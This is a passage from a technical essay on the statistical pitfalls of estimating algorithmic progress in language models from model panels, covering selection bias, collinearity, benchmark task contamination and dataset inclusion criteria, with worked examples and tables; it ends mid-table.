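$$q_D = \exp\big(\beta'(Y - Y_0) + \epsilon\big)$$

Here β′ is the yearly growth rate of data efficiency, and ε measures how far a particular model is above or below the trend. If ε is 0.69, the model's algorithms make each token about twice as effective as it would be on trend, because e^0.69 is about 2. Parameters have a matching term.

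Whitfill fits a straight time trend to the logarithm of efficiency and defines ε as the remainder, so ε averages zero and is uncorrelated with the date. The note describes ε as the difference between labs in the same year, but it also includes any departure from the trend that all labs share, such as a sudden jump when the transformer arrived.

To keep the algebra short, Whitfill assumes that models have so many parameters that only the amount of data limits them, and that the irreducible loss E is zero. Dataset size D then does the job that compute does in a simple forecast. Taking logarithms gives

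$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\epsilon$$

The panel contains the loss, the dataset size and the date, but not ε. A regression on the panel can therefore fit only the first three terms on the right-hand side, and ε is the omitted variable.

### How large the bias is

The size of the bias depends on how closely ε follows the amount of data. Let h be the yearly growth of ln D along the panel's trend line, and let V be the variance of ln D around that line. Then define

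$$s = \frac{\text{Cov}(\ln D, \epsilon)}{V}$$

If s, the selection slope, is 0.25, a model with 1% more data than the trend for its date tends to have algorithms worth about another 0.25% of data. If s is negative, models with unusually large datasets for their date tend to have worse algorithms.

The part of ε that goes along with extra data is s times the distance of ln D from its trend. Substituting this into the equation for ln L and collecting terms shows what a regression on a very large panel would find:

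$$\hat\beta = \beta(1+s), \qquad \hat\beta_{\text{year}} = \beta_{\text{year}} - \beta s h$$

The hats mark estimates. With positive selection, the regression overstates the benefit of data. Datasets have also grown over the years, so it attributes too much of the improvement between years to data and too little to algorithms. Both errors lower the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, which is the ratio of the yearly coefficient to the data exponent. If P is the true rate, β_year/β, the bias is

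$$\hat P - P = -(P + h)\,\frac{\text{Cov}(\ln D,\epsilon)}{V + \text{Cov}(\ln D,\epsilon)}$$

Whitfill derives this formula from the regression's covariance equations and uses it to prove that the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low if labs with better algorithms use more data, and too high if they use less.

The theorem has four conditions. The first three are that datasets have grown over time, that more data reduces the loss, and that algorithms have improved. Whitfill considers these three very mild. The fourth is that the covariance is greater than −V, or equivalently that s is greater than −1. If s were below −1, models with more data would have so much worse algorithms that they performed worse on average, and more data would appear to raise the loss in the regression.

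For a numerical example, let true progress be 0.45 a year, so that better algorithms multiply the value of data by about 1.57 each year. Let ln D grow by 1 a year and have a variance of 1 around its trend. With a covariance of +0.25, the estimate is

$$0.45 - 1.45 \times \frac{0.25}{1.25} = 0.16$$

With a covariance of −0.25, it is

$$0.45 + 1.45 \times \frac{0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.93$$

The estimated yearly gain in data efficiency is therefore about 1.17-fold in one case and 2.5-fold in the other. The table shows the same example with stronger selection.

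| Selection slope s | Estimated data exponent, as a multiple of the true one | Estimated progress per year (true value 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 0.25 | 4.80 |
| −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| +0.25 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| +0.45 | 1.45 | 0 |
| +1.00 | 2.00 | −0.28 |

As s approaches −1, the estimated exponent approaches zero, and dividing by it makes estimated progress grow without limit. Positive selection has a smaller absolute effect, but a slope of 0.45 is enough to hide all the progress in this example.

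Selection does not change the estimated total. Multiplying the formulas out gives

$$\hat\beta h + \hat\beta_{\text{year}} = \beta h + \beta_{\text{year}}$$

The two sides are the estimated and true yearly falls in log loss when data keep growing at their usual rate. Selection only changes how much of the improvement is credited to data and how much to algorithms, so it does not harm trend forecasts.

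The same algebra applies to a regression of log-odds on compute. Suppose the rival model from the earlier comparison is right, with a return to compute of 0.5 and a yearly algorithmic gain of 0.48. If the selection slope is 0.6, the regression will produce the other model's values, 0.8 and 0.30. A slope of 0.6 means that labs with ten times the trend level of compute tend to have algorithms worth another fourfold increase in compute. Selection this strong would explain the whole seven-point gap between the two forecasts for frozen compute.

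### Do better labs use more compute or less?

An AI lab with efficient algorithms may choose to buy more compute, because each dollar of compute buys a larger improvement. It may also find it easier to raise money. Whitfill makes a related argument for positive selection, that the firms with the largest datasets also tend to have the best algorithms because skill at building data pipelines goes together with skill at designing algorithms.

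A lab that only wants to stay ahead of its rivals may use less data when its algorithms are better, which makes selection negative. Whitfill imagines that Anthropic's algorithms are so much better than xAI's that Anthropic can release the better model with a modest dataset, even if xAI uses a massive one. If Anthropic only cares about being in the lead, it has no reason to use more data.

In the extreme case, every lab in a given year would aim for the same loss and stop adding data once it got there. A lab whose algorithms helped as much as doubling the data would need only half as much data. The selection slope would be exactly −1, and models with large and small datasets would perform equally well. The regression would therefore show no benefit from data, even though every lab needed data to reach its target.

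Real labs probably have both motives, and Whitfill does not settle the sign. The size of their effect also depends on why labs' budgets differ. A university group may train small models because it cannot afford large ones, whatever the quality of its algorithms. Such differences increase V without adding to the covariance, so they bring the selection slope closer to zero. A panel with a wide range of budgets could therefore have less bias than one limited to a few leading companies, if the poorer groups' algorithms are about as good as the richer groups'.

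The gap between two estimates may reflect negative selection. In the 2025 paper by Ho, Denain and colleagues, the LLaMA families gave a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed. The appendix to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports a twentyfold fall from an alternative calculation using ordinary least squares, the standard regression method. A regression that understates the return to compute would produce a gap in this direction, but errors in the compute figures can also make the return look too small. The two estimates' ranges also overlap, and the regression's runs from 7-fold to 40-fold.

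### What the simulation adds

Whitfill also ran a simulation using the dataset sizes and dates of the models in the 2024 panel. It generated artificial losses from a known rule, with a data exponent of 0.37 and true progress of 45% a year (a logarithmic rate of 0.45). The ε values came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half the average accumulated progress. Whitfill varied the correlation between ε and ln D from −1 to 1, generated 1,000 artificial panels at each value, and fitted the regression to each panel.

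The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year with a correlation of +0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. These results almost match those in the numerical example, which used a covariance of 0.25 and a variance of 1, giving a selection slope of 0.25. Under the bias formula, the two simulated estimates are consistent with each other only if ln D grows by about 0.95 a year in the panel and the selection slope is about ±0.25, the same size as in the example. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a slope of only about 0.25 here because the slope also depends on how widely ε and ln D vary.

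Whitfill warns readers not to take the exact magnitudes too seriously, since they are sensitive to the assumed distribution of ε, especially its variance. Under the formula, doubling the standard deviation of ε while keeping the correlations at ±0.5 would double the selection slope, and the estimates would be roughly zero and 190% instead of 16.5% and 93%. The simulation confirms that the algebra is right and that moderate selection could matter a great deal. But Whitfill had to assume how much labs' algorithms differ and how strongly that affects their choice of compute, so the simulation is not evidence about either.

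### Is algorithmic progress overstated ninefold?

For evidence about real labs, Whitfill compares two estimates of the data exponent β. Hoffmann and colleagues trained many models of different sizes with the same algorithms, so this kind of selection cannot affect their results. Whitfill puts the exponent from their work, and from a 2024 reanalysis by Besiroglu and colleagues, at about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' panel estimate was 0.040, about a ninth as large. An exponent that is too small suggests negative selection. Since the rate of progress is β_year divided by β, Whitfill's first estimate is that progress may be overstated by a factor of about nine.

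If the true rate of algorithmic progress were nine times slower, the compute needed for a given loss would take more than six years to halve instead of 8.4 months, and growth in compute would account for nearly all past improvement. Whitfill calls the argument "very much a first-pass" one and notes that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

The arithmetic behind the ninefold figure also has a problem, because it corrects the exponent β but not β_year. The panel estimate of β_year is 0.036, so the estimated rate of progress in using data is 0.036/0.040, or 0.9 a year. Replacing 0.040 with 0.37 lowers this about ninefold, to 0.1. But according to the theorem's formula, selection that distorts β also distorts β_year, and the second distortion is large because datasets are growing quickly.

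The fully corrected figure appears in neither paper, but it follows from Whitfill's simplified model and the growth rate of 0.95 implied by the simulation. The easiest route is through the total, which selection leaves unchanged. With the panel's coefficients, the log loss fell by

$$0.040 \times 0.95 + 0.036 = 0.074$$

a year. If the true exponent were 0.37, growth in data alone would have reduced it by 0.37 × 0.95, or about 0.35 a year. The only way to reconcile these numbers is for algorithms to have raised the log loss by about 0.28 a year. Dividing by 0.37 gives true progress of about −0.75 a year, which means that labs got less than half as much out of each token every year as they had the year before.

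That is absurd, and it contradicts the theorem's condition that algorithms have improved. The required selection slope of −0.89 is also not believable, because it means a lab with ten times as much data as the trend predicts would tend to have algorithms so poor that its data was only as useful as about 1.3 times the usual amount. Selection alone therefore can't explain the gap between 0.04 and 0.37, at least in this simplified model.

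The table shows what the same calculation gives for other values of the true exponent.

| True data exponent | Selection slope needed | True progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.040 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.050 | −0.20 | 0.53 |
| 0.060 | −0.33 | 0.28 |
| 0.070 | −0.43 | 0.11 |
| 0.078 | −0.49 | 0 |
| 0.370 | −0.89 | −0.75 |

A ninefold overstatement is still possible. It would require a true exponent of only about 0.07, and a selection slope of −0.43 is not obviously implausible. But the comparison with experiments isn't good evidence for an overstatement that large, because an exponent of 0.37 would imply something much stranger than slow progress.

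The result would still be negative if the inputs were somewhat different. With both panel coefficients at the top of their 95% intervals (0.062 and 0.080), an exponent of 0.37 still implies progress of about −0.6 a year. Ho and colleagues describe the experimental exponents as closer to 0.3, which gives −0.70. With the central coefficients, progress could be positive only if datasets had grown by less than about 12% a year, whereas a growth rate of 0.95 means they grew roughly 2.6-fold a year.

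The simplified model is a bigger source of doubt because it treats data as the only input. The 2024 equation divides progress between data and parameters, but very imprecisely. The 95% interval for β_year runs from −0.002 to 0.080, so the data term alone shows no statistically significant progress. The ratio β_year/β is 0.9 in the main fit, 1.9 in a version that treats transformers separately, and about 0.5 in one that allows for correlation between models from the same paper. In both alternative versions, an exponent of 0.37 again implies negative progress in the one-input model. A full correction would also need the selection slope for parameters, which nobody has estimated.

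### Why else the exponents might differ

Ho and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and explained it by the range of their data. Their fit implies that loss falls with compute at an exponent of roughly 0.05, close to the 0.048 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 but far from Hoffmann and colleagues' figure of around 0.3. The two older scaling laws make very different predictions for very small and very large models, but their curves have similar slopes between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP. About 80% of the models with known compute in the 2024 panel used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, so much of the panel is in a range where the exponents are hard to distinguish.

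Curves with such different exponents can look alike if one levels off towards an irreducible loss, E. An exponent of 0.37 applies only to the part of the loss that more data can remove. If that part is 11% of the total, a 1% increase in data reduces the total loss by only about 0.04%. A formula with E set to zero would describe the same models with an exponent of about 0.04, even if labs didn't choose compute based on how good their algorithms were.

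Ho and colleagues considered this possibility and gave it little weight, because their data exponent stayed at 0.040 when they added an irreducible-loss term. But the fit put that term at about zero for WikiText-103. Since the regression failed to detect the irreducible loss, it can't show that this loss is unimportant.

If the exponent is small because the formula lacks a floor, the yearly coefficient is too small by about the same proportion. Their ratio, which is the estimated rate of algorithmic progress, would then be roughly right and would not need the ninefold correction.

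### The reply from Epoch AI

One of the 2024 paper's authors responded in Epoch AI's newsletter, conceding that the assumption of equal quality across labs is "clearly false" and calling the note "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". The author also reported that Whitfill had found a bug in the paper's code, though fixing it changed the numbers little. With updated data, the central estimate of the yearly fall in compute needed is unchanged, but the 95% interval is much wider, from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

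The author nevertheless guesses that the true figure is around tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80% chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold. One reason is that several methods all show fast progress. Their agreement is weak evidence against selection bias, because the estimates the post compares for the main training run all come from models that labs chose to build and so may share the bias.

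A comparison between two OpenAI models is more informative. The post reports that gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute, so extra compute can't explain the difference. The post estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score fell 2-fold to 5-fold per year, using the relation between compute and MMLU scores across OpenAI's non-reasoning models. Selection could still affect this estimate, because later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute. That would make the benefit of compute look too large and the estimated fall too small. The estimate could also be too large, because a small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, whose training compute isn't counted in the comparison.

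In training experiments, researchers decide how much compute each algorithm gets, which avoids the problem of labs' choices. Based on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the post estimates that the compute needed for a given performance falls about 2.2-fold a year for models trained with 10²³ FLOP. That figure extrapolates from runs about 100,000 times smaller and relies on other studies for the contribution of better data. A ninefold correction to the 2024 estimate would leave a yearly fall of only about 1.1-fold. The OpenAI comparison and the experiments don't measure quite what the 2024 paper did, but both make a correction that large look unlikely.

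## Compute and calendar time rise together

If labs ignored their algorithms when buying compute, the bias that Whitfill describes would disappear, but a panel could still fail to show how much of the improvement came from compute. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. The leading labs have scaled up at similar rates, so the newest models usually have the most compute as well, and few models are new with little compute or old with a lot.

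### How few models separate compute from date

In the worked example, training compute grows fourfold a year. If every model followed that path exactly, log₁₀ C would equal c₀ + 0.6t, where c₀ is its starting value. Putting this into the basic regression gives

$$\text{log-odds} = (a + r c_0) + (0.6\,r + g)\,t + \text{error}$$

The data would determine the sum 0.6r + g, which is 0.78 in the example, but not r or g separately. Even a return of zero, with algorithms producing the whole 0.78, would fit the data equally well.

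Real models depart from the path, because some labs spend more than others and most also release small models. Let w be the standard deviation of log₁₀ C around its trend, n the number of models, and σ the standard deviation of the regression's error. Then

$$\text{SE}(\hat r) \approx \frac{\sigma}{w\sqrt{n}}$$

The left-hand side is the standard error, which is how far the estimate typically falls from the true value by chance alone. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate. The table shows the result for 50 models with σ = 0.4, release dates with a standard deviation of one year, and a true return of 0.8.

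| Typical distance of compute from its trend | Correlation of log compute with date | Standard error of r | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26-fold (w = 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.57 | −0.3 to 1.9 |
| Twofold (w = 0.3) | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Tenfold (w = 1) | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

The standard error of the total, 0.6r + g, is about 0.06 in all three rows. A panel of frontier models can therefore be very good for forecasting the trend even if it is nearly useless for a conditional forecast. Including recent small models increases w, which makes it easier to separate r from g.

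### Imprecision, bias and spurious regression

Collinearity alone makes an estimate imprecise but not biased. More data of the same kind would improve precision slowly. The panel in the first row would need 5,000 models to match the precision of the third. Adding models would not remove bias. Collinearity can still make selection bias worse, because that bias grows as the budget differences unrelated to labs' algorithms shrink.

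One response to imprecision is to add assumptions. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula to about a hundred image classifiers, with separate coefficients for compute, data and the yearly improvement in the use of each. The panel was too small to determine all of them, and when they refitted the formula to random resamples, the data coefficients took unrealistic values about 5% of the time. They therefore gave each coefficient a prior (an initial assumption about its likely value) centred on zero. These deliberately loose priors made the fit stable, but where the panel provides little evidence about a coefficient, its estimate depends largely on the prior.

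Leaving the date out of the regression is worse. Suppose compute had no effect and algorithms alone produced the yearly gain of 0.78. With the panel in the table's first row, a regression of log-odds on compute alone would still estimate a return of about 1.3. Compute would appear to account for 77% of the variation in results, and the estimate would be about 13 standard errors from zero. This is a spurious regression, in which two series appear related only because both have trends. Other quantities that rose over the same period, such as the number of lawyers AI labs employ, would probably appear related to results too.

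Putting the date back works in this example because progress follows a straight line. Actual progress has partly come in steps, such as transformers and later reasoning models, and growth in compute can speed up or slow down for years at a time. Two such series can drift together by chance, and subtracting a straight line from each does not prevent this.

The standard errors will also be too small, because the usual formula treats each model as an independent observation. If 50 models all benefit from one breakthrough, they provide much less evidence about how algorithms improve than 50 independent models would. A common remedy is to relate yearly changes in capability to yearly changes in compute, which removes a shared long-run trend. But ten years of data contain only nine such changes for the frontier, so the estimate would be very noisy.

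### One dataset, many answers

The 2025 benchmark paper by Ho and colleagues shows how much an estimate can depend on the method. Its main estimate, from the LLaMA families, is sixfold, and it also reports results from several other methods applied to the same capability scores.

| Method | k | Algorithmic gain per year | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes within families | 0.168 | 0.30 | 6× | 1–50× |
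| One pooled slope, capability leaders | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| One pooled slope, algorithm leaders | 0.22 | 0.27 | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
| Joint regression on compute and date | 0.12 | 0.37 | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct matching | – | – | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, except in the first and last rows. The first row's range covers the confidence intervals of all three families, and the last row's covers the estimates for ten levels of capability. The joint regression's k is calculated from its other two figures.

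For the pooled slope, Ho and colleagues plotted capability against the logarithm of compute for every model with a compute estimate and drew one line through them all. This uses far more models than three families can provide. But newer models tend to have better algorithms as well as more compute, so the line credits compute with part of what algorithms did. Roughly,

$$k_{\text{pooled}} \approx k + b\,d$$

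where b is the yearly algorithmic gain and d is how many years later, on average, a model came out for each extra unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Both b and d are positive, so the pooled slope is too high. If the family slope is right, d is only about 0.18. In a panel made up entirely of frontier models with fourfold yearly growth, d would be 0.72 and the pooled slope about 0.38, more than twice the family slope. The bias is presumably smaller here because the panel includes many recent models with modest compute.

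The upward bias in k explains the low estimates of 2.7-fold and 3.5-fold. They differ because the first tracks models that set capability records, while the second tracks models with the best algorithms after subtracting compute's contribution. With the family slope, switching to the second group raises the estimate from sixfold to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

The pooled slope also gives the narrowest intervals in the table. Neither overlaps the joint regression's interval of 7 to 40, so the disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance, and the pooled slope is certainly biased.

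The joint regression estimates k and b together, so it does not have to attribute the whole trend to compute. Ho and colleagues warn that compute scaling and algorithmic improvement are correlated, which makes it hard to say which contributed more. But that correlation alone would not bias k downward, and 0.12 is well below the family average. Negative selection and errors in the compute figures could explain the low value, and so could labs training some of the smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. The main dataset leaves out models known to have been trained this way, but labs often don't disclose it. Restoring the known cases and adding a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, changes the main estimate only from about sixfold to about fivefold.

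The LLaMA 3.1 family alone also gives an estimate of 20-fold, with the same k of 0.12. The method therefore matters about as much as the choice of family.

Ho and colleagues used direct matching, which avoids regressing capability on compute. They took a band of capability 0.3 units wide, found the first model in it with a compute estimate, and then looked for later models there that used less compute than any before them. If at least three models qualified, they fitted a line to estimate how quickly the compute requirement fell. They repeated this for ten overlapping bands, and the estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold.

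Part of the spread comes from the width of the bands. A model at the bottom of a band is 0.3 units less capable than one at the top, and at the family slope, closing that gap takes about six times as much compute. A model that seems efficient may therefore just be weaker. Short gaps between releases cause even larger errors. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that trend continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable and uses it mainly as a check.

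Expressing progress as a fall in the compute needed makes the disagreement look larger than it is for most forecasts. The compute needed falls by a factor of e^(b/k), and methods that give a low k also tend to give a high b, so the errors compound. Forecasting progress at constant compute requires only b. One of the paper's units equals about 24 points on the current Epoch Capabilities Index, so the first four rows put the algorithmic gain at 5 to 9 points a year, out of a total of about 13. Those estimates differ by less than a factor of two, while the estimated reductions in compute, from 2.7-fold to 20-fold, differ by more than a factor of seven.

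This matters for a calculation by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates what it would take for AI systems that help with AI research to make progress accelerate by itself, without any growth in compute or human staff. The rough answer is that one more index point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The calculation assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and takes the return to compute, 6.5 index points per unit of the natural log of compute, from a regression across models. The LLaMA families imply only about 4 points, so that return is probably too high, for the same reason as the pooled slope.

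The error matters less than one might expect. The formula multiplies the return to compute by the logarithm of the yearly improvement in algorithms, and that product is b, measured in index points. If b is 5 to 9, the threshold is about 12% to 22%. The estimated actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, below that whole range.

### When the saving depends on scale

All these estimates except direct matching assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every level of performance. Earlier research on image recognition gives a reason to doubt this. Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 popular models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012. The requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. But Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold depending on the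 accuracy the models had to reach.

Early models can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, so new algorithms seem to save little. If the target is hard, early models might need an enormous amount of compute or never reach it, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from algorithms. Either target can be valid, but a forecaster has to choose one that suits the question.

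*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides experimental evidence for language models. In one set of experiments, the team started with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, changed one component at a time, and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes helped only modestly:

- Replacing the older optimizer SGD with AdamW, which adjusts the parameters more efficiently, reduced the compute needed 1.67-fold.
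- Rotary position encoding, a newer way to represent word order, gave a 1.44-fold improvement over the original method.
- Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, gave 1.87-fold.
- Different schedules for the learning rate, the size of each adjustment during training, made less than 5% difference.

The gains also overlap. Multiplying the individual estimates, including the one for replacing the LSTM with a transformer, gives a 21.7-fold saving, but the combined saving was only 7.9-fold. Removing one part from a modern design can do extra harm because the other parts were designed to work with it, so combining the results of such experiments may exaggerate total progress.

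The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted the scaling law

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

to each type. The 1.9 is the irreducible loss. The exponent α came out at 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer with most of the later improvements removed had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

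The gap between the transformer and the LSTM, by contrast, grows with compute. To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM's compute must grow as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The transformer's saving therefore grows as its compute to the power 0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the saving was 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a saving of about 77-fold.

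Extending the curves to a 2023 compute budget, and adding published estimates for methods the team could not test, gives a 3,360-fold total saving in compute since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. In logarithmic terms, 88% of that saving comes from two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 finding that labs had been making models too large for their datasets. The second accounts for a factor of 3.7. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the saving over the whole period could be only about 20-fold.

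The totals for large models are very uncertain, and the dependence on scale has better support than any of them. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the 3,360-fold saving would become 485-fold or 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the measured range. The LSTM's exponent could also improve with more careful tuning, because researchers have put much less effort into scaling LSTMs than transformers.

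It also means that the measured rate of progress depends on the design used as the baseline. Suppose a lab trains a transformer with mixture of experts, using the same recipe every year and increasing only its compute. Mixture of experts activates only part of the network for each token. The paper finds that this lab's algorithmic advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against an ordinary transformer.

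### What a date coefficient misses if compute stops growing

A panel regression can record such an advantage as a steady yearly gain. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple model that shows the danger. Researchers usually assume that capability C is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

$$C = A\,T$$

Cunningham and colleagues compare this with an extreme alternative,

$$C = \min(A, T)\,T$$

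in which better algorithms help only until A reaches T. Beyond that point, a lab needs more compute to benefit from them.

Suppose good algorithms are plentiful, so A is always greater than T. Capability is then T². If compute grows fourfold a year, capability grows 16-fold. An analyst who believes the usual formula would divide capability by compute and conclude that algorithms are improving fourfold a year. The table shows what happens if compute stops growing after the second year.

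| Year | Training compute | Actual capability | Analyst's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 256 | 256 |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4,096 |

The analyst's formula fits the first three years perfectly, and no statistic calculated from those years would reveal the mistake. But the date coefficient was measuring a benefit of compute, so it becomes wrong as soon as compute stops growing. The forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker involves a different problem, in which less compute means fewer experiments and therefore fewer discoveries. In the analyst's case, labs could be unable to use their discoveries however many they made.

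One could test the two formulas by training a model in year 2 with the latest algorithms but only one unit of compute. The usual formula predicts a capability of 16 and the alternative predicts 1. The 20-fold saving at 10¹⁶ FLOP suggests that the truth is in between, because better algorithms have helped small models, but much less than the extrapolations suggest they have helped large ones.

Cunningham and colleagues regard the experiments as conclusive evidence against the usual formula, but they do not conclude that algorithms would stop improving if compute stopped growing. Labs may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and had little reason to look for anything else. If compute were limited for a long time, they might look for ways to get more from small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The date coefficient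 cannot predict how well that would work, because it was estimated from a period when the leading labs had no such limit.

### Training on the test task

Newer models may also score higher because their training included more material that resembles the tests, which can happen without any test questions leaking. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) calls it task contamination when a model has seen any example of the same task, even if it has never seen the benchmark itself. A lab that wants its model to solve school mathematics problems has good reason to train it on such problems.

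The same survey cites two studies in which OpenAI's models did significantly better on benchmarks released before the model than on later ones, after adjusting for difficulty. *Task Contamination* (2023) looked for direct evidence of contamination in the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chat models built from LLaMA. Some of the data contained examples of the test tasks, and even a few examples could improve scores.

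If this kind of practice increases over time, a regression counts its effect as algorithmic progress. Suppose 0.10 of the worked example's yearly gain of 0.30 comes from more practice on test-like tasks. The other 0.20 would then cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.8 a year, rather than 2.4. If labs also gave their largest models the most practice, the regression would overestimate the return to compute too.

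Ho and colleagues tested whether such practice affects their capability scores. Among benchmarks created since 2024, they compared those on which a major lab had publicly reported results with those on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about two months of progress. A difference this large could easily arise by chance (average p-value 0.22).

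That is mildly reassuring, but the gap would bias the date coefficient if it grew over time, and the test measured only its average size. If the whole 0.12 had built up over two years, it would have added 0.06 a year, or a fifth of the estimated algorithmic gain. Publicly reporting a score is also only a rough sign that a lab trained for a benchmark, since labs can train on similar tasks without reporting anything.

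Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed a more direct correction in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They fine-tune all the models on the same task data before testing them, rather than trying to find out how much each model has already trained on similar data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) calls this procedure train-before-test. An older model that did badly because it had never seen the question format can then catch up, while a newer model that has already trained heavily on similar data should gain less.

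Uncorrected scores show how well models perform as labs release them, which is what a forecast of next year's benchmark results needs. Corrected scores are better suited to judging whether the underlying methods have improved, because they compare models after the same preparation. The difference matters for long forecasts because more training on a type of task will add little once every new model has been trained on it thoroughly.

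Fine-tuning also has to use suitable data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that the same model can perform quite differently after training on different sets of reasoning problems, so comparisons between models depend partly on the researcher's choice of set. An official training set does not always help. MMLU's consists mainly of reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge.

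## Which models enter the panel

The biases described so far would arise even if a panel contained every language model ever trained. Real panels contain only some of them, and these differ systematically from the models left out, which causes selection bias.

A model has to pass four filters to enter a panel.

1. The lab finishes the training run and releases the model. Labs abandon runs that go badly and keep some finished models to themselves.
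2. Somebody tests the model and publishes the score.
3. The lab discloses the training compute, or an outsider can estimate it.
4. The analyst keeps the model in the dataset.

The benchmark paper by Ho and colleagues gives examples of the fourth filter. They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks and models known to have been trained on the outputs of larger models. If a model had several scores on one benchmark from different test set-ups, they kept the best. Relaxing the minimum number of benchmarks produced more outliers but similar capability estimates overall, so that rule seems fairly harmless.

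### When a filter causes bias

In the basic regression, let u stand for everything that affects a model's result apart from compute and the general trend, including how good its algorithms are for their date. Among the models that pass all four filters, the average result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{log-odds} \mid C, t, \text{in panel}] = a + r\log_{10}C + g\,t + \mathbb{E}[u \mid C, t, \text{in panel}]$$

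The regression finds the right r and g if the last term is the same at every level of compute and every date.

A filter that depends only on compute doesn't affect that term. If analysts drop every model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP, they remove good and bad models alike. The estimate becomes less precise because the range of compute is narrower, but its average stays the same. This holds only if the formula is right, because if the true relation is curved, the slope above 10²³ FLOP will differ from the slope below it. The filter also doesn't remove any existing confounding.

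A filter that depends on results generally causes bias. Suppose the panel includes only models above some score. A model trained with a lot of compute will usually pass whatever its algorithms are like, but a model trained with little compute needs unusually good algorithms. The average u is then higher among the low-compute models, which flattens the fitted line and makes the return to compute look too low.

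### Epoch AI's criteria and the four types of model

Epoch AI's database held 3,545 AI models of all kinds on 13 June 2026, and it marks some of them as notable. A model needs to meet only one of these criteria:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
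- state-of-the-art performance, typically on a recognized benchmark
- historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

A model can enter the panel through the cost criterion, which selects on compute, or the performance criterion, which selects on results. This selection creates a correlation between compute and algorithm quality in the panel even if there is none among all models.

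Suppose that compute is either high or low for its date, that algorithm quality is too, and that the four combinations are equally common, so compute and quality are uncorrelated. Models with high compute qualify through their cost, and those with low compute but good algorithms qualify through their performance. Only models that are low on both are excluded. Among the models that qualify, all of the low-compute ones have good algorithms, compared with half of the high-compute ones, and the correlation is −0.5.

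A negative correlation makes estimated algorithmic progress too high, as Whitfill's theorem on the sign of the bias implies. The size of the error depends on how much the types differ. The worked example has a return of 0.8, a yearly algorithmic gain of 0.30 and fourfold yearly growth in compute. If high compute is ten times low compute, and good algorithms are worth another tenfold increase in compute, the selection slope is −0.5. The regression would then give a return of 0.4 and a yearly gain of 0.54, so the compute needed for a fixed score would appear to fall 22-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. If good algorithms were worth only a doubling of compute, the correlation would still be −0.5, but the apparent fall would be 3.5-fold a year.

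Leaving out a different type of model can reverse the bias. The table uses the version in which good algorithms are equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute.

| Type left out | How it might happen | Correlation | Estimated return (true value 0.8) | Estimated yearly fall in compute needed (true value 2.4×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute, poor algorithms | Nobody considers the model notable | −0.5 | 0.4 | 22× |
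| High compute, good algorithms | A leading lab keeps its compute secret | −0.5 | 0.4 | 22× |
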